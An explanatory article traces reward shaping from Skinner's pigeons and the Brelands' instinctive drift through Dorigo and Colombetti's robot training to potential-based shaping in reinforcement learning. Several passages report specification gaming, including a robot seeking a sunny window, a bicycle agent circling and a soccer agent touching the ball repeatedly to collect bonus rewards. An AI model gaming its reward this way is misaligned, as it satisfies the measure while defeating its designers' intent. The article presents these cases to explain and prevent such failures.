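# Shaping behavior with rewards, from Skinner's pigeons to reward shaping in reinforcement learning

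## How Skinner trained animals by successive approximation

Shaping is a way of teaching a behavior that the learner does not yet perform. The trainer rewards whatever the learner already does that is closest to the target, waits until this becomes common, and then rewards only something closer. The American psychologist B. F. Skinner (1904–1990) worked out the method with pigeons in the 1940s, and animal trainers, teachers and therapists took it up. *Training Petting Zoo Sheep to Act Like Petting Zoo Sheep* reports that zoo staff have used it to draw blood from grizzly bears and to get antelopes to walk into crates. In the 1990s roboticists borrowed the word and part of the method. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a program learns from numerical rewards, shaping now usually means adding extra rewards to guide the learning. Shaping always involves rewarding something other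 than the finished behavior for a while, and much of the later trouble comes from how the learner responds to those rewards.

### Reinforcement and extinction

Psychologists call Skinner's procedure behavioral shaping, and it depends on two processes. One is reinforcement, in which a consequence, such as food, makes the behavior before it more frequent. Skinner's textbook *Science and Human Behavior* (1953; online edition, B. F. Skinner Foundation, 2014) gives a practical test of whether an event reinforces. The experimenter makes the event follow some response and counts whether the response becomes more common, regardless of what the animal was expected to like. The effect of food also depends on hunger, so a pigeon that has learned to stretch its neck for food stops doing so once it is full.

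Extinction, the decline of a response that no longer brings reinforcement, is much slower than learning. A single reinforcement may make a response substantially more frequent, but the decline can take many hours. A pigeon that earned food only occasionally may respond 10,000 times before it more or less stops. The pigeon may also turn away from the apparatus, coo and flap its wings. Animals tend to vary their behavior just after food stops coming, and a trainer can use this because one of the variations may be closer to the target.

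### From a slight turn to a peck

Skinner's standard example is a hungry pigeon in a box with a spot on the wall. The trainer wants the bird to peck the spot and proceeds as follows:

1. Give food whenever the bird turns slightly toward the spot, from anywhere in the box. Turning becomes more frequent.
2. Withhold food until the bird makes a slight movement toward the spot.
3. Reward positions closer and closer to the spot, and stop rewarding the earlier ones.
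4. When the bird stands at the spot, reward only a forward movement of the head.
5. Finally, reward only contact between beak and spot.

Skinner wrote that shaping a peck usually takes two or three minutes with a bird that knows the box and the food tray. A trainer who just waited for a complete peck might wait hours, days or weeks.

The method works because behavior varies continuously, and rewarding one end of the range moves the whole range. Suppose a pigeon holds its head between 20 and 25 centimeters above the floor and the trainer wants 35. The bird never raises its head that high, so the trainer cannot start by rewarding 35. But giving food for anything above 24 might move the range to between 22 and 28, and the trainer can then require 27, which the bird never reached before. Skinner called repeating this process successive approximation, and it can build behavior whose original probability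 was zero. The trainer has to stop rewarding the earlier steps, because a bird that still got food for raising its head to 24 centimeters would have little to gain from raising it higher.

Timing is the hard part in practice. In *How to Teach Animals* (1951), Skinner warned amateur trainers that a delay of even one second between behavior and reward destroys much of the effect. Nobody can deliver food that fast, so he recommended a conditioned reinforcer, a signal that the animal has learned to associate with food, such as the click of a toy "cricket". The trainer clicks at the right instant and then gives the food. Skinner also warned that if the trainer holds out too long for the next step, a dog may stop doing the current one, and the trainer must then rebuild it. He estimated that a beginner could teach a dog to touch a cupboard handle with its nose in about five minutes.

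Skinner admitted one gap in his account. The pigeon's approach to the spot is continuous, but the peck tends to appear as a finished movement. He left open whether the adult bird had learned to peck long before or pecking is inborn in pigeons, and he judged that such inborn units were rare, at least among vertebrates.

### Flour mill, magazine, Dalmatian

Skinner wrote about shaping before he had done it by hand. In *The World's First Look at Shaping* (2001), Gail Peterson, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, compared Skinner's early publications with his later memoirs. In a 1937 reply to two critics, Skinner gave the impression that he had trained rats to press a lever by rewarding successive approximations himself, but his apparatus had delivered all the food. Some forty years later he conceded that he had never shaped lever pressing that way, but added, "I was sure it could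 be done."

Skinner finally tried shaping an animal's behavior by hand in 1943, on the top floor of a flour mill in Minneapolis. He and two students, Keller Breland and Norman Guttman, were working on a secret wartime project to have pigeons guide weapons. While they waited for government approval, they decided to teach a pigeon to bowl. *When B.F. Skinner Discovered Shaping*, by the animal trainer Karen Pryor, describes how Skinner disconnected the automatic feeder and worked the switch himself. He rewarded the bird for looking at the ball, then for touching it, then for pecking it harder, and very quickly it was knocking the ball all over the compartment. The result amazed the three men. Skinner recalled, in a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *Cumulative Record. Chapter 11* (2022), that the sight led Breland to give up a promising career in psychology and train animals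 commercially.

The word "shaping" first appeared in print in Skinner's 1951 *Scientific American* article. He explained in it how to teach a dog to raise its head and turn in a sort of dance. Peterson thinks Skinner had probably never trained a dog when he wrote this, but Breland and his wife Marian had, and they may have told him how well it went. Joseph Roddy, a writer for the picture magazine *LOOK*, read the article and asked for proof. He brought a young Dalmatian called Agnes to Harvard and asked Skinner to make her run up the wall.

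Skinner first paired the photographer's flash with small cubes of beef, so that the flash could serve as the conditioned reinforcer and each rewarded step would be photographed. He put horizontal stripes on the wall to judge the head height of Agnes, a Dalmatian, and triggered the flash only when her head passed a higher stripe than before. Twenty minutes later she was running up the wall, and *LOOK* printed the pictures in May 1952. Peterson credits some of this to luck, since Dalmatians are keen jumpers and the stripes, which Skinner had meant as a guide for himself, probably gave her something to jump at. Other tricks or breeds could take longer.

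### Setting the criterion by rule

A trainer who works by eye decides from moment to moment when to ask for more and how much more to ask for, so no two trainers shape an animal in quite the same way. The psychologist John Platt removed this judgment in 1973 with percentile schedules, whose workings Galbicka, Kautz and Jagers (1993), in *Response acquisition*, explain. The experimenter measures each response on some scale and keeps the last *m* measurements. The next response earns a reward if it exceeds the *k*-th lowest of them. If responses are independent and their distribution is stable, the chance of a reward is

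1 − *k*/(*m* + 1).

The *m* old values cut the scale into *m* + 1 intervals, and the next response is equally likely to fall into any of them. Of these intervals, *m* + 1 − *k* lie above the *k*-th lowest value, so an experimenter who wants to reward a share *w* of responses sets *k* = (*m* + 1)(1 − *w*).

An exercise trial, *Adaptive goal setting and financial incentives*, used this method to set daily walking goals. One participant's step counts over nine days, in ascending order, were 1,250, 1,332, 3,136, 5,431, 5,552, 5,890, 6,402, 7,301 and 10,103. The researchers took the sixth lowest, 5,890, and rounded it up to a goal of 5,900. Here *m* is 9 and *k* is 6, so the chance of beating 5,890 the next day is 1 − 6/10, or 40%. Each new count then replaces the oldest. If the participant walks 7,000 steps and the oldest count was 1,250, the sixth lowest rises to 6,402. If the participant walks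 only 2,000 and the oldest count was 10,103, it falls to 5,552. The 40% is approximate because step counts on neighboring days are not independent, and someone who is steadily improving will beat the old counts more often than the formula predicts.

A small *m* gives a crude estimate of the learner's current behavior, while a large *m* includes behavior the learner has left behind. In *Shaping academic task engagement with percentile schedules*, Athens, Vollmer and St Peter Pipkin used the method to lengthen the time four students stayed on a task, and got the best results with a fairly large *m* of 20 observations. In *Shaping in the 21st century*, Galbicka recommended percentile schedules for use outside the laboratory because every trainer would then apply the same standard while still adjusting it to the individual.

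In an experiment by Galbicka and colleagues, 30 rats pressed a left lever as many times as they liked on each trial, then ended the run with one press on a right lever. At first, a third of all trials earned a food pellet regardless of the run's length, and the rats averaged about three left presses. The experimenters then set a target of 12 left presses. A run now earned food only if it was closer to 12 than about two thirds of the recent runs on the same side of 12. The average rose to about 10, and 29 of the 30 rats ended up near the target.

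The rats got no extra food for making longer runs. The schedule rewarded one trial in three throughout and broke ties by chance at the same rate, so a rat that kept making identical short runs would have eaten just as often with far fewer presses. Models that predict behavior from overall rates of reward all predict short runs here. The rats made longer runs because a run longer than their recent ones was more likely to bring food on that trial. Shaping can evidently lead a learner to work harder over a whole session for no more reward.

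A percentile schedule sets the size of each step according to the animal's progress. Eckerman, Hienz and colleagues, in *Shaping the location of a pigeon's peck*, fixed the steps in advance to find out what size and pace work best. Their pigeons pecked at a response area ten inches wide, and only pecks at certain places brought grain. The experimenters moved the rewarded place back and forth across the area in steps of 0.5 to 3 inches, and gave between 25 and 400 reinforcers at each step before moving on. Every step size worked, and larger steps shifted the birds' pecking farther. Moving on after 25 reinforcers worked about as well as staying for 400. The most efficient method was therefore to use fairly large steps and move through them quickly.

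This finding runs against the natural caution of trainers who fear losing the last step. But these pigeons already knew how to peck and only had to do it somewhere else, and pigeons sometimes peck three inches from the usual place anyway. The finding is weaker evidence about large steps toward a movement the animal has never made.

### Rewarding the wrong thing

Skinner knew that people shape behavior without meaning to. His example was a busy mother who answers her child only when the child raises its voice. She gets used to the new volume and soon answers only louder calls. She raises the criterion step by step, just as Skinner raised the line for the dog's head, and ends up with a child who shouts and whines.

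In an earlier experiment, reported in *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner set no criterion and fed pigeons regardless of what they did. He kept eight birds at 75% of their normal weight and put them for a few minutes a day in a cage where a clock swung a food hopper into reach for five seconds at regular intervals. Six of them developed a habit so distinct that two observers could agree perfectly in counting it. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner, a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar, two swung head and body like a pendulum, and one made brushing movements toward the floor.

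Skinner attributed these habits to coincidence. Whatever the bird happens to be doing when food arrives, it does more often. If the wait is short enough, the next food is then more likely to arrive during the same behavior. An interval of 15 seconds worked very well and one of a minute much less well, though an established habit survived longer intervals. One pigeon that hopped from side to side made more than 10,000 hops after Skinner stopped the food. When he brought the habit back, extinguished it again and restarted the timed feeding, the bird began walking around the cage instead.

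Other researchers have not confirmed Skinner's explanation. Scott (1982) reviews the evidence in *A Model of Response-Reinforcer Contingency* and gives the most weight to a 1971 study by Staddon and Simmelhag, who closely watched six pigeons under similar conditions. The birds did various things early in each interval, then pecked just before the food came. In the first sessions, other behaviors had coincided with food more often than pecking had, so by Skinner's account those behaviors should have become more common than pecking. Staddon and Simmelhag concluded that pecking was a response to the approach of food, much as Pavlov's dogs salivated at a signal.

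Scott also describes a 1978 experiment in which rats could push a hanging rod in any direction. Each rat preferred one direction, and food given regardless of direction did not strengthen that preference. When the experimenters rewarded only pushes close to a target direction, the rats quickly concentrated their pushes there. In Scott's own three experiments with this apparatus, shaping worked better the more tightly food depended on pushing the right way. Chance coincidences between behavior and food may therefore do less harm than Skinner thought. The pigeons' pecking is more worrying because it came from the birds' own nature, without any trainer rewarding it.

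### Instinctive drift

Keller and Marian Breland, who had studied under Skinner, met this problem at the company they founded to train animals for zoos, fairs, shop windows and television. In *The Misbehavior of Organisms* (Breland and Breland, 1961), they reviewed 14 years of work with 38 species and more than 6,000 animals. Most of it had gone well, but they also described a series of failures that nothing in their own training had prepared them for.

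In the mildest case, chickens only had to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds to get food. More than half began to scratch vigorously at the platform, and they scratched more persistently the longer they had to wait. The Brelands gave up the original plan and sold the act as a dancing chicken, which might make over 10,000 useless scratches in a three-hour day. In another act, a chicken had to peck a plastic capsule off the end of a slide. After doing this correctly a few times, at least 20% of the birds began to drag capsules back into the cage and hammer them on the floor, which brought no food. Some did this with over half of the capsules.

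The Brelands tried to train a raccoon to put coins into a metal box. It easily learned to pick up a single coin, but was reluctant to let go and rubbed it against the inside of the box first. When the Brelands required two coins for each reward, the raccoon spent seconds and then minutes rubbing the coins together and dipping them into the box without releasing them. The rubbing grew worse even though it earned no reward, and the Brelands had to abandon the act.

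The pigs are the most telling case because they had mastered the task. Each pig carried large wooden coins to a piggy bank, four or five for one reward, and at first did it quickly and neatly. Over weeks or months it slowed down, repeatedly dropping a coin on the way, rooting at it, and tossing it in the air. Eventually a pig needed about 10 minutes to move four coins about six feet, and it no longer earned enough food for the day. The Brelands supposed that the pig was not hungry enough, but making it hungrier made the rooting worse. The same thing happened with one pig after another.

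The Brelands noticed that in each case the trained behavior had slid toward the way the species naturally gets its food, even when this delayed the reward or lost it. Chickens scratch for food and hammer at seed pods and insects, raccoons rub and wash crayfish, and pigs root. The Brelands named this instinctive drift. They blamed three unstated assumptions in conditioning theory: that an animal arrives in the laboratory as a blank slate, that differences between species hardly matter, and that any response is about as easy to attach to one stimulus as to another. They picked their examples from a large number of cases, had no control groups, and do not say how often training failed overall. Still, it is hard to explain away a pig going hungry when it knows how to do the task that would earn it food.

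Later experiments with pigeons suggest a mechanism. In 1968 Brown and Jenkins lit a key in the wall shortly before each delivery of food, which came regardless of what the bird did. The pigeons began to peck the key, and in later versions many kept pecking even when each peck canceled the food. The signal for food had come to trigger the behavior that the species directs at food itself. On this view, the coin was such a signal for the pig and the raccoon. Every successful trial strengthened the link between coin and food, and so strengthened the behavior that ruined the training.

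Marian Breland told CattleDog Publishing in a 2001 interview that biologists and comparative psychologists had seized on the article, while many behavior analysts saw it as a desertion of their science. Skinner did too at first, she said, "But we made up with him." She insisted that the couple had never abandoned conditioning and had only wanted trainers to look at the animal in front of them. The article supports her account, since the couple wrote in it that conditioning techniques work and that the fault lies in the philosophy behind them.

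### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Computer scientists call a learner, such as a robot or a program, an agent. At each step, the agent faces a situation, called its state, takes an action, and receives a numerical reward. The return is the sum of these rewards over time, usually with later ones discounted. With a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the return is *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …, so at γ = 0.9 a reward of 1 counts for about 0.35 if it comes ten steps later. A policy is a rule for which action the agent takes in each state, and an optimal policy has the highest expected return. A sparse reward comes rarely, often only when the task is complete, as when a trainer gives a pigeon no food until its first full peck.

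## How Dorigo and Colombetti shaped robots

In the early 1990s, Marco Dorigo and Marco Colombetti of the Politecnico di Milano began to train robots with rewards and punishments instead of programming every movement. They presented the method in the paper *Robot shaping* (1994) and gave a fuller account in a 1998 book of the same name. Most of their robots were small wheeled machines with light sensors, bumpers and sonar, linked to a desktop computer that ran the learning software. The robots learned to follow a light, return home when a noise sounded, gather "food", or find a light behind an obstacle.

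### From sensor to movement

A pigeon can already learn from food, but a robot needs a program that rewards can change. Dorigo and Colombetti used ALECSYS, which is a learning classifier system, a kind of program invented by the American computer scientist John Holland. It contains many simple rules, or classifiers, each pairing a condition with an action. Each rule also has a strength, a number that rises and falls with the rule's record of success. The program repeats the same cycle for every move:

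1. The sensors post messages, for example a string of bits giving the direction of a light.
2. Every rule whose condition matches a message proposes its action.
3. If the proposals conflict, the program chooses between them by strength. The stronger rule usually wins, but not always, so weaker rules sometimes get a trial. The winner gives up part of its strength.
4. The motors carry out the chosen action.
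5. A separate piece of software judges the move and raises or lowers the strength of the rules that caused it.

In Holland's scheme, a condition is a string of 0s, 1s and wildcards (#), which match either digit. If the first bit means "light on the left" and the second means "light on the right", the condition 1# matches any case with a light on the left.

A rule can also respond to a message from another rule, so several rules may lead up to a movement that only the last of them triggers. Holland's "bucket brigade" passes credit back along this chain. Suppose rule A detects the light and posts a message, and rule B responds to the message by turning the robot left. Both start with a strength of 100 and give up a tenth of their strength each time they act. A gives 10 to the system, B gives 10 to A, and B receives a reward of 20 for the turn. A is back at 100 and B now has 110. In the next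 round, A again gives up 10 but gets 11 from B, so some of the reward reaches A even though only B is rewarded directly. A now has 101 and B has 119.

Rewards can only strengthen or weaken rules that already exist. To make new ones, ALECSYS uses a genetic algorithm, another of Holland's inventions, which copies strong rules, swaps parts between them and changes a few symbols at random. Skinner could rely on the natural variation in a pigeon's movements for new behavior to reward, but in ALECSYS most of the variation has to come from the genetic algorithm.

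All this takes a lot of computing, and a real robot needs its next command quickly. In *Alecsys and the AutonoMouse*, Dorigo (1995) dealt with this problem by running the system on parallel hardware, dividing the task among several smaller classifier systems, and using training to reduce the number of cycles the robot needed to learn.

### The reinforcement program

Dorigo and Colombetti used the term "reinforcement program" for the software that evaluates the robot's moves. It does what Skinner did by hand with the feeder switch, and because it can respond after every move, it largely avoids the delays that Skinner warned trainers about. It also issues punishments, whereas Skinner's pigeon trainer only gave or withheld food. Shalizi reports, with some regret, that rewards and punishments together worked better than rewards alone.

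The program needs a way to measure progress. *Robot Learning using Learning Classifier Systems Approach* gives the example of a robot looking for a recharging source. The payoff is the change in the robot's distance from the source, and it is larger for moves that bring the robot closer. A distance sensor can often measure this change automatically.

A designer can write such a program without working out which motor commands will bring the robot closer. *Incremental Robot Shaping*, a later paper that Dorigo and Colombetti wrote with Urzelai and Floreano, gives this as a reason to prefer reinforcement learning to supervised learning, in which a program learns from correct answers. A single number that grades behavior is fairly easy to produce, while supervised learning would need an error value for each step.

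### A light, a noise and a shelter

In one task Shalizi describes, a robot should follow a light but run for shelter when it hears a loud noise. A trainer could teach the whole pattern at once, which Dorigo and Colombetti called holistic shaping. In modular shaping, the trainer teaches one module to follow the light and another to run for shelter, then teaches a coordinator to choose between them.

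Modular shaping is faster here because each module can ignore most of the robot's surroundings. Suppose that the direction of the light takes four bits, the direction of the shelter another four, and the noise one. A single classifier system that receives all nine bits has 3⁹, or 19,683, possible conditions, since each position can hold a 0, a 1 or a wildcard. Three separate modules have far fewer:

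| Module | What it receives | What earns a reward | Possible conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Direction of the light (4 bits) | Getting closer to the light | 3⁴ = 81 |
| Shelter | Noise and direction of the shelter (5 bits) | Getting closer to the shelter during a noise | 3⁵ = 243 |
| Coordinator | Whether each module proposes a move (2 bits) | Choosing the shelter module whenever it proposes a move | 3² = 9 |

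The three modules together have 333 possible conditions, while the single system has about 59 times as many. The bit counts are only illustrative, but the reduction grows quickly as a robot gets more sensors. The coordinator has the least to learn, because it needs no information about lights or shelters and must learn only that hiding takes priority over chasing.

Once the first two modules work well enough, the trainer can also switch off their learning so that training the coordinator cannot spoil them. Designing the coordinator's rewards is often the hardest part, because each reward concerns one local choice and the designer has to make sure that these choices add up to the right overall behavior.

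### Matching the training to the task

The 1994 paper compared three controller designs. A monolithic controller is one classifier system that handles everything. A flat controller has several systems side by side, and a hierarchical one adds coordinators that learn to combine the basic responses. The robots learned best when both the controller and the training strategy matched the structure of the target behavior. For the light and the shelter, that meant a hierarchical controller and modular training.

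The two choices also depend on each other. Shalizi reports that modular training suited controllers with several specialized systems, while monolithic controllers did better with holistic training. The finding therefore doesn't support small steps for every controller, because dividing the lessons helps little if the controller has no matching parts to store them.

Modular training requires the trainer to know something about how the robot produces its behavior, whereas a holistic trainer can judge that behavior entirely from outside. Dorigo and Colombetti still strongly advised designers to break complex behavior into simpler parts as far as they could. They wanted the robot to learn faster, and they wanted its designer to be able to understand its final behavior at least partly.

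Urzelai and colleagues later combined a modular controller with holistic training, for robots that explored, recharged their batteries and handled objects. In each short period, the module with the highest activation controlled the motors. The engineers programmed some modules by hand and let others learn, and a genetic algorithm evolved the connections between them. When they added a module, they kept the older connections from changing, much as Dorigo and Colombetti had frozen finished behaviors. A module that had stopped learning started again if its performance fell below a threshold, such as 90% positive signals.

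Their learning rule also shows how little a learner can infer from a punishment. Each motor command was a string of bits. When a command was punished, the rule made its opposite more likely, so punishing 0110 would favor 1001. This is sound if there are only two possible commands, but with four bits there are 15 alternatives to a bad command, and its exact opposite may be no better. A learner can infer more from a reward, which identifies at least one command that worked.

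### Simulated and real robots

Dorigo and Colombetti usually tried their ideas in simulation first. As the two researchers had expected, simulated robots learned better than real ones, because real motors and sensors never work quite as they should. Both fairly quickly reached a high level of performance, and both did better on basic behaviors than on complex ones. The 1994 paper reports that the simulation results "carry smoothly to real robots", which can be true even if real robots score somewhat lower.

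Learning also helped the robots cope with defects. Dorigo's AutonoMouse learned to approach a light despite various kinds of disturbance ("noise") and deliberate damage ("lesions"). Shalizi calls some of the damage fairly drastic. The method can tolerate these problems because the reinforcement program bases rewards on where the robot goes. If one wheel runs slowly, rules that steer against the resulting curve will earn more rewards, and nobody has to measure the fault or write a correction for it. Dorigo and Colombetti also trained commercial robots, including an industrial arm, to show that the method did not depend on their own hand-built machines.

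### When the robot learns the wrong thing

Dorigo and Colombetti regarded the reinforcement program as a high-level specification of the behavior they wanted. Instead of a programmer translating this specification into detailed instructions, the robot learns the behavior by trial and error in its actual surroundings. Urzelai and colleagues pointed out that the result can therefore depend on features of the world that nobody has modeled and that the designer may not know about. This sensitivity lets a robot compensate for a slow wheel, but it also makes the finished controller hard to understand. The team therefore considered a final assessment of the robot's behavior more important than testing is for ordinary software.

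Urzelai and colleagues give two possible reasons why a finished robot does not do its job. If the robot has not learned what its trainers taught it, the engineer should look at the learning process. If it has learned correctly but they taught it the wrong thing, the engineer should look at the reinforcement program.

Suppose an engineer wants a robot to go to a lamp, and a program rewards the robot whenever its light sensors register a brighter reading. The laboratory also has a sunny window, and the engineer finds the robot parked there. If the robot has earned few rewards, the learning itself probably failed. If it has been collecting rewards steadily, it has learned what the program rewards, and more training will only make it better at finding windows. The reward record alone cannot reveal this error, because it shows the robot succeeding, so somebody has to compare the robot's behavior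 with the original purpose. AI researchers now call this kind of behavior specification gaming.

Neither diagnosis fits the Brelands' pigs, which mastered the right task and then gradually began rooting instead. A classifier system has no inborn way of getting food to revert to, so an engineer has one less cause of failure to consider than an animal trainer.

### Theory, memory and delayed reward

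Shalizi admired the book but found it rather light on theory. It observes that some training methods work better than others but doesn't explain why quantitatively. This limits the advice about matching the controller to the behavior, because a designer has to decide how the behavior is structured before training starts. Urzelai and colleagues conceded that "basic behavior" is a fuzzy idea. Grasping an object may be a basic action in one project and a long sequence of actions in another, and they thought designers could learn only from experience where to stop dividing a behavior.

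Shalizi's other criticism concerns delayed reward. The reinforcement program constantly nudges the robot, and the nudges may not add up to the right result. Rewarding the robot only for completing the task would be simpler, but the program would then have to work out which rules, perhaps active long before, deserved the credit. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. The bucket brigade addresses part of it by passing credit back along a chain of rules, but Shalizi judged that Dorigo and Colombetti had largely left the problem of long delays unsolved. He wondered whether their techniques for teaching sequences might help.

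The basic classifier system clears its messages after each move, so the robot can react only to what it currently senses. Colombetti and Dorigo (1994) gave a simulated robot a simple memory by adding an internal state, which let it choose its next action partly by what it had done before. This made the robot's actions harder for the trainer to judge, because the trainer cannot see that state. For example, if a robot has to visit two lamps in turn, whether heading for the left one is a mistake may depend on which lamp its internal state marks as next.

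Colombetti and Dorigo dealt with ambiguous situations by letting the robot signal them to the trainer. They also gave it a sensor that registered whether the last reinforcement had been a reward or a punishment, and with it the robot developed rules for recovering from errors. Alternatively, the robot could learn to coordinate its behavior in a simpler setting, where the trainer could always tell whether it was acting correctly, and then transfer the skill to the harder one.

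### A robot closer to the animal trainer's method

Robot training only partly resembles the way psychologists train laboratory animals, though Urzelai and colleagues called the two "remarkably similar." Skinner kept raising the standard for a reward, whereas a program that rewards every move toward a light can keep the same standard throughout training.

In *Shaping robot behavior using principles from instrumental conditioning*, Saksida, Raymond and Touretzky (1997) followed animal training more closely. Their robot started with "innate" behaviors, each a sequence of actions together with the conditions that allow them. Well-timed reinforcements then edited these sequences. Saksida and Touretzky (1997) explained in a companion paper, *Application of a model of instrumental conditioning to mobile robot control*, that such editing could greatly change the size of an existing behavior or shift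 its direction. They trained Amelia, a mobile robot with a gripper and a color camera, on several tasks, all variations on pursuing an object.

Saksida and Touretzky argued that animals learn so well partly because they do not start from scratch with each new task, and that machine learning had neglected this. They built Amelia's new behaviors by modifying its inborn ones, although inborn behavior had ruined some of the Brelands' acts. This approach probably works best when the target behavior resembles something the robot already does. Amelia's tasks were all built from object pursuit, so they do not test the approach on anything very different. Dorigo and Colombetti's method depends less on the robot's starting behavior, but the program has more to learn.

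### Easier tasks or extra rewards

By the end of the 1990s, researchers were using "shaping" for two techniques. One, now called curriculum learning, trains an agent on a sequence of easier tasks that lead up to the hard one. The other keeps the task as it is and adds rewards for partial progress.

*Reward Functions for Accelerated Learning* (Matarić, 1994) belongs mainly to the second tradition. Maja Matarić proposed rewarding an agent for several goals instead of one, and adding "progress estimators" that reward it for getting nearer to a goal. She tested this on four mobile robots learning to forage. A robot that has to find an object and carry it home may go a long time without completing the task, but a progress estimator can reward it along the way for getting closer to home.

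In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) used "shaping" for a sequence of problems. Their agent learned to balance a simulated bicycle and then to ride it to a goal. In *Shaping in Reinforcement Learning by Changing the Physics of the Problem*, Randløv (2000) extended this idea by altering the physics so that an agent could begin with an easier version of the same problem.

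Dorigo and Colombetti had used elements of both techniques. Their modular training was a sequence of lessons, and their reinforcement program rewarded partial progress. The program's rewards were usually the only ones the robot received, so there was no separate task reward for them to conflict with. Caironi and Dorigo (1997) added a trainer's immediate rewards to the task's delayed rewards to test whether the combination would speed up Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the return from each action in each state. With two sources of reward, an agent may earn more reward by collecting the trainer's rewards than by finishing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem when they rewarded their agent for progress toward the goal and it rode the bicycle in circles.

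## Adding rewards without changing the best policy

In Randløv and Alstrøm's bicycle experiment, the agent rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters. Klassen (2016) quotes their explanation in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*: they rewarded the agent for driving toward the goal but did not punish it for driving away. The agent therefore earned reward on roughly half of every lap and lost none on the other half.

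Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a similar failure in robot soccer. The designers wanted the agent to score goals, and they added a reward for getting the ball. The agent "vibrated" against the ball, touching it again and again, and never tried to score. A smaller extra reward might prevent this, but Parr warns that such rewards are hard to balance. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced several well-known bugs of this kind to the form of the extra reward, and proved which form leaves the best policy unchanged, however large the reward.

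### Charging for the way back

Suppose an agent moves along a track with positions 0 to 3, starting at 0. It loses 1 point per step and gains 10 for reaching position 3, which ends the episode. Rewards are not discounted. Going straight to the goal takes three steps and earns 10 − 3 = 7 points. If we add a shaping reward of 3 points for every step toward the goal, going straight earns 16. But an agent that shuttles between 0 and 1 for 100 steps collects the shaping reward 50 times and earns 150 − 100 = 50 points, and it earns more the longer it shuttles.

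Ng and colleagues' remedy starts with a potential function Φ, which assigns each state a number estimating how promising it is. When the agent takes action *a* in state *s* and arrives in state *s′*, the shaping reward is

F(*s*, *a*, *s′*) = γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*),

where γ is the task's own discount factor. This is potential-based reward shaping. On the track, let Φ be 3 times the position, except at the goal, where it is 0. A step from 0 to 1 still earns 3 extra points, but a step back now costs 3. The final step into the goal costs 6, which takes back what the agent earned on the way.

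| What the agent does | Task reward alone | With the bonus | With the potential |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes straight to the goal | 7 | 16 | 7 |
| Shuttles for 100 steps | −100 | 50 | −100 |

The same cancellation happens on any path. Over *T* steps, the discounted shaping rewards add up to

[γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀)] + γ[γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁)] + … = γᵀΦ(*s*_T) − Φ(*s*₀).

Each state in between contributes its potential once with a plus sign, when the agent arrives, and once with a minus sign, when it leaves. These terms cancel, leaving only the potentials at the two ends of the path, so the agent can't gain reward by going in a loop. This requires the γ in the formula. Parr mentions that practitioners sometimes leave it out, but without it, in a task with γ = 0.9, a trip from 0 to 1 and back would earn 3 − 0.9 × 3 = 0.3 points, and the agent could repeat it.

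### The proof and its converse

The proof uses *Q*\*(*s*, *a*), the best expected return an agent can get after taking action *a* in state *s*. It satisfies the Bellman equation, which splits that return into the next reward and the best that can follow:

*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γ max *Q*\*(*s′*, *a′*)].

Here E is the average over the possible next states, and the maximum is over the next action *a′*. Now subtract Φ(*s*) from both sides, then add γΦ(*s′*) inside the brackets and take it away again:

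*Q*\*(*s*, *a*) − Φ(*s*) = E[*R*(*s*, *a*, *s′*) + γΦ(*s′*) − Φ(*s*) + γ max (*Q*\*(*s′*, *a′*) − Φ(*s′*))].

The two terms after *R* are the shaping reward F, so *Q*\* − Φ satisfies the Bellman equation of the shaped task. Under the usual conditions that equation has only one solution, so *Q*\* − Φ is the shaped task's *Q*\*. Shaping lowers the value of every action in a state by the same amount, Φ(*s*), so the best action doesn't change. Klassen points out that the same shift holds for any policy, so a policy nearly optimal in the shaped task is also nearly optimal in the original one.

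Ng and colleagues also proved that a shaping reward must be potential-based if it is to leave the best policy unchanged for any dynamics (how actions lead to new states) and any task reward. Other shaping rewards can still be harmless in a particular task. On the track, where each step loses 1 point, a one-sided bonus of 1 point would do no harm, because a step forward and a step back would gain 1 point and lose 2. If each step lost only 0.25 points, the same bonus would let the learner gain points by shuttling back and forth.

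A designer who knows the task well can therefore use other bonuses safely. Skalse and colleagues (2022) later characterized all the reward changes that preserve a given task's optimal policies, in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. A potential-based bonus is attractive because the designer can be sure it preserves these policies without knowing the task's dynamics.

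### When an episode stops early

The sum over a path still contains γᵀΦ(*s*_T), the discounted potential of the last state, and the agent's actions determine which state that is. Suppose the trainer stops an episode when the agent is at position 2. The agent keeps the 6 points it received for getting there because it never takes the step that would cancel them.

These unearned points can change the best policy. Suppose the goal gives only 3 points and the trainer stops every episode after four steps. Going to the goal earns 0, while moving from 0 to 1 to 2, back to 1 and again to 2 earns −4. Adding 6 unearned points raises the second path's total to 2, so the agent does better by staying away from the goal.

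*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two goals. One gives no reward and has a potential of 1,000, and the other gives a reward of 100 and has a potential of 10. From a neighboring state with potential 0, the shaped rewards for reaching them are 1,000γ and 100 + 10γ, so the agent prefers the goal with no reward whenever γ is above 10/99, or about 0.1. Ng and colleagues had dealt with shaping rewards given in a goal state, but had not considered this case, where the problem comes from the shaping reward for entering the goal.

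Grześ had earlier proposed giving no shaping reward for the final step, but this only moves the problem back to the previous state. His solution is to set the potential to 0 wherever an episode stops, including at an arbitrary time limit. A state where one episode stops can keep its normal potential in episodes that pass through it. On the track, the agent would then lose 3 for stepping into position 2 if that was the last step allowed, so it would not keep any unearned reward.

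### Choosing a potential

The theorem allows any potential, including a useless one, so it does not guarantee faster learning. Ng and colleagues suggested using an approximation of *V*\*(*s*), the best return obtainable from each state, as the potential. On the track, these values are 7, 8 and 9 for positions 0, 1 and 2. With these values as potentials, every step forward has a shaped reward of 0, and every step back has −2. The agent can then choose correctly by comparing the next rewards, without looking ahead to the goal.

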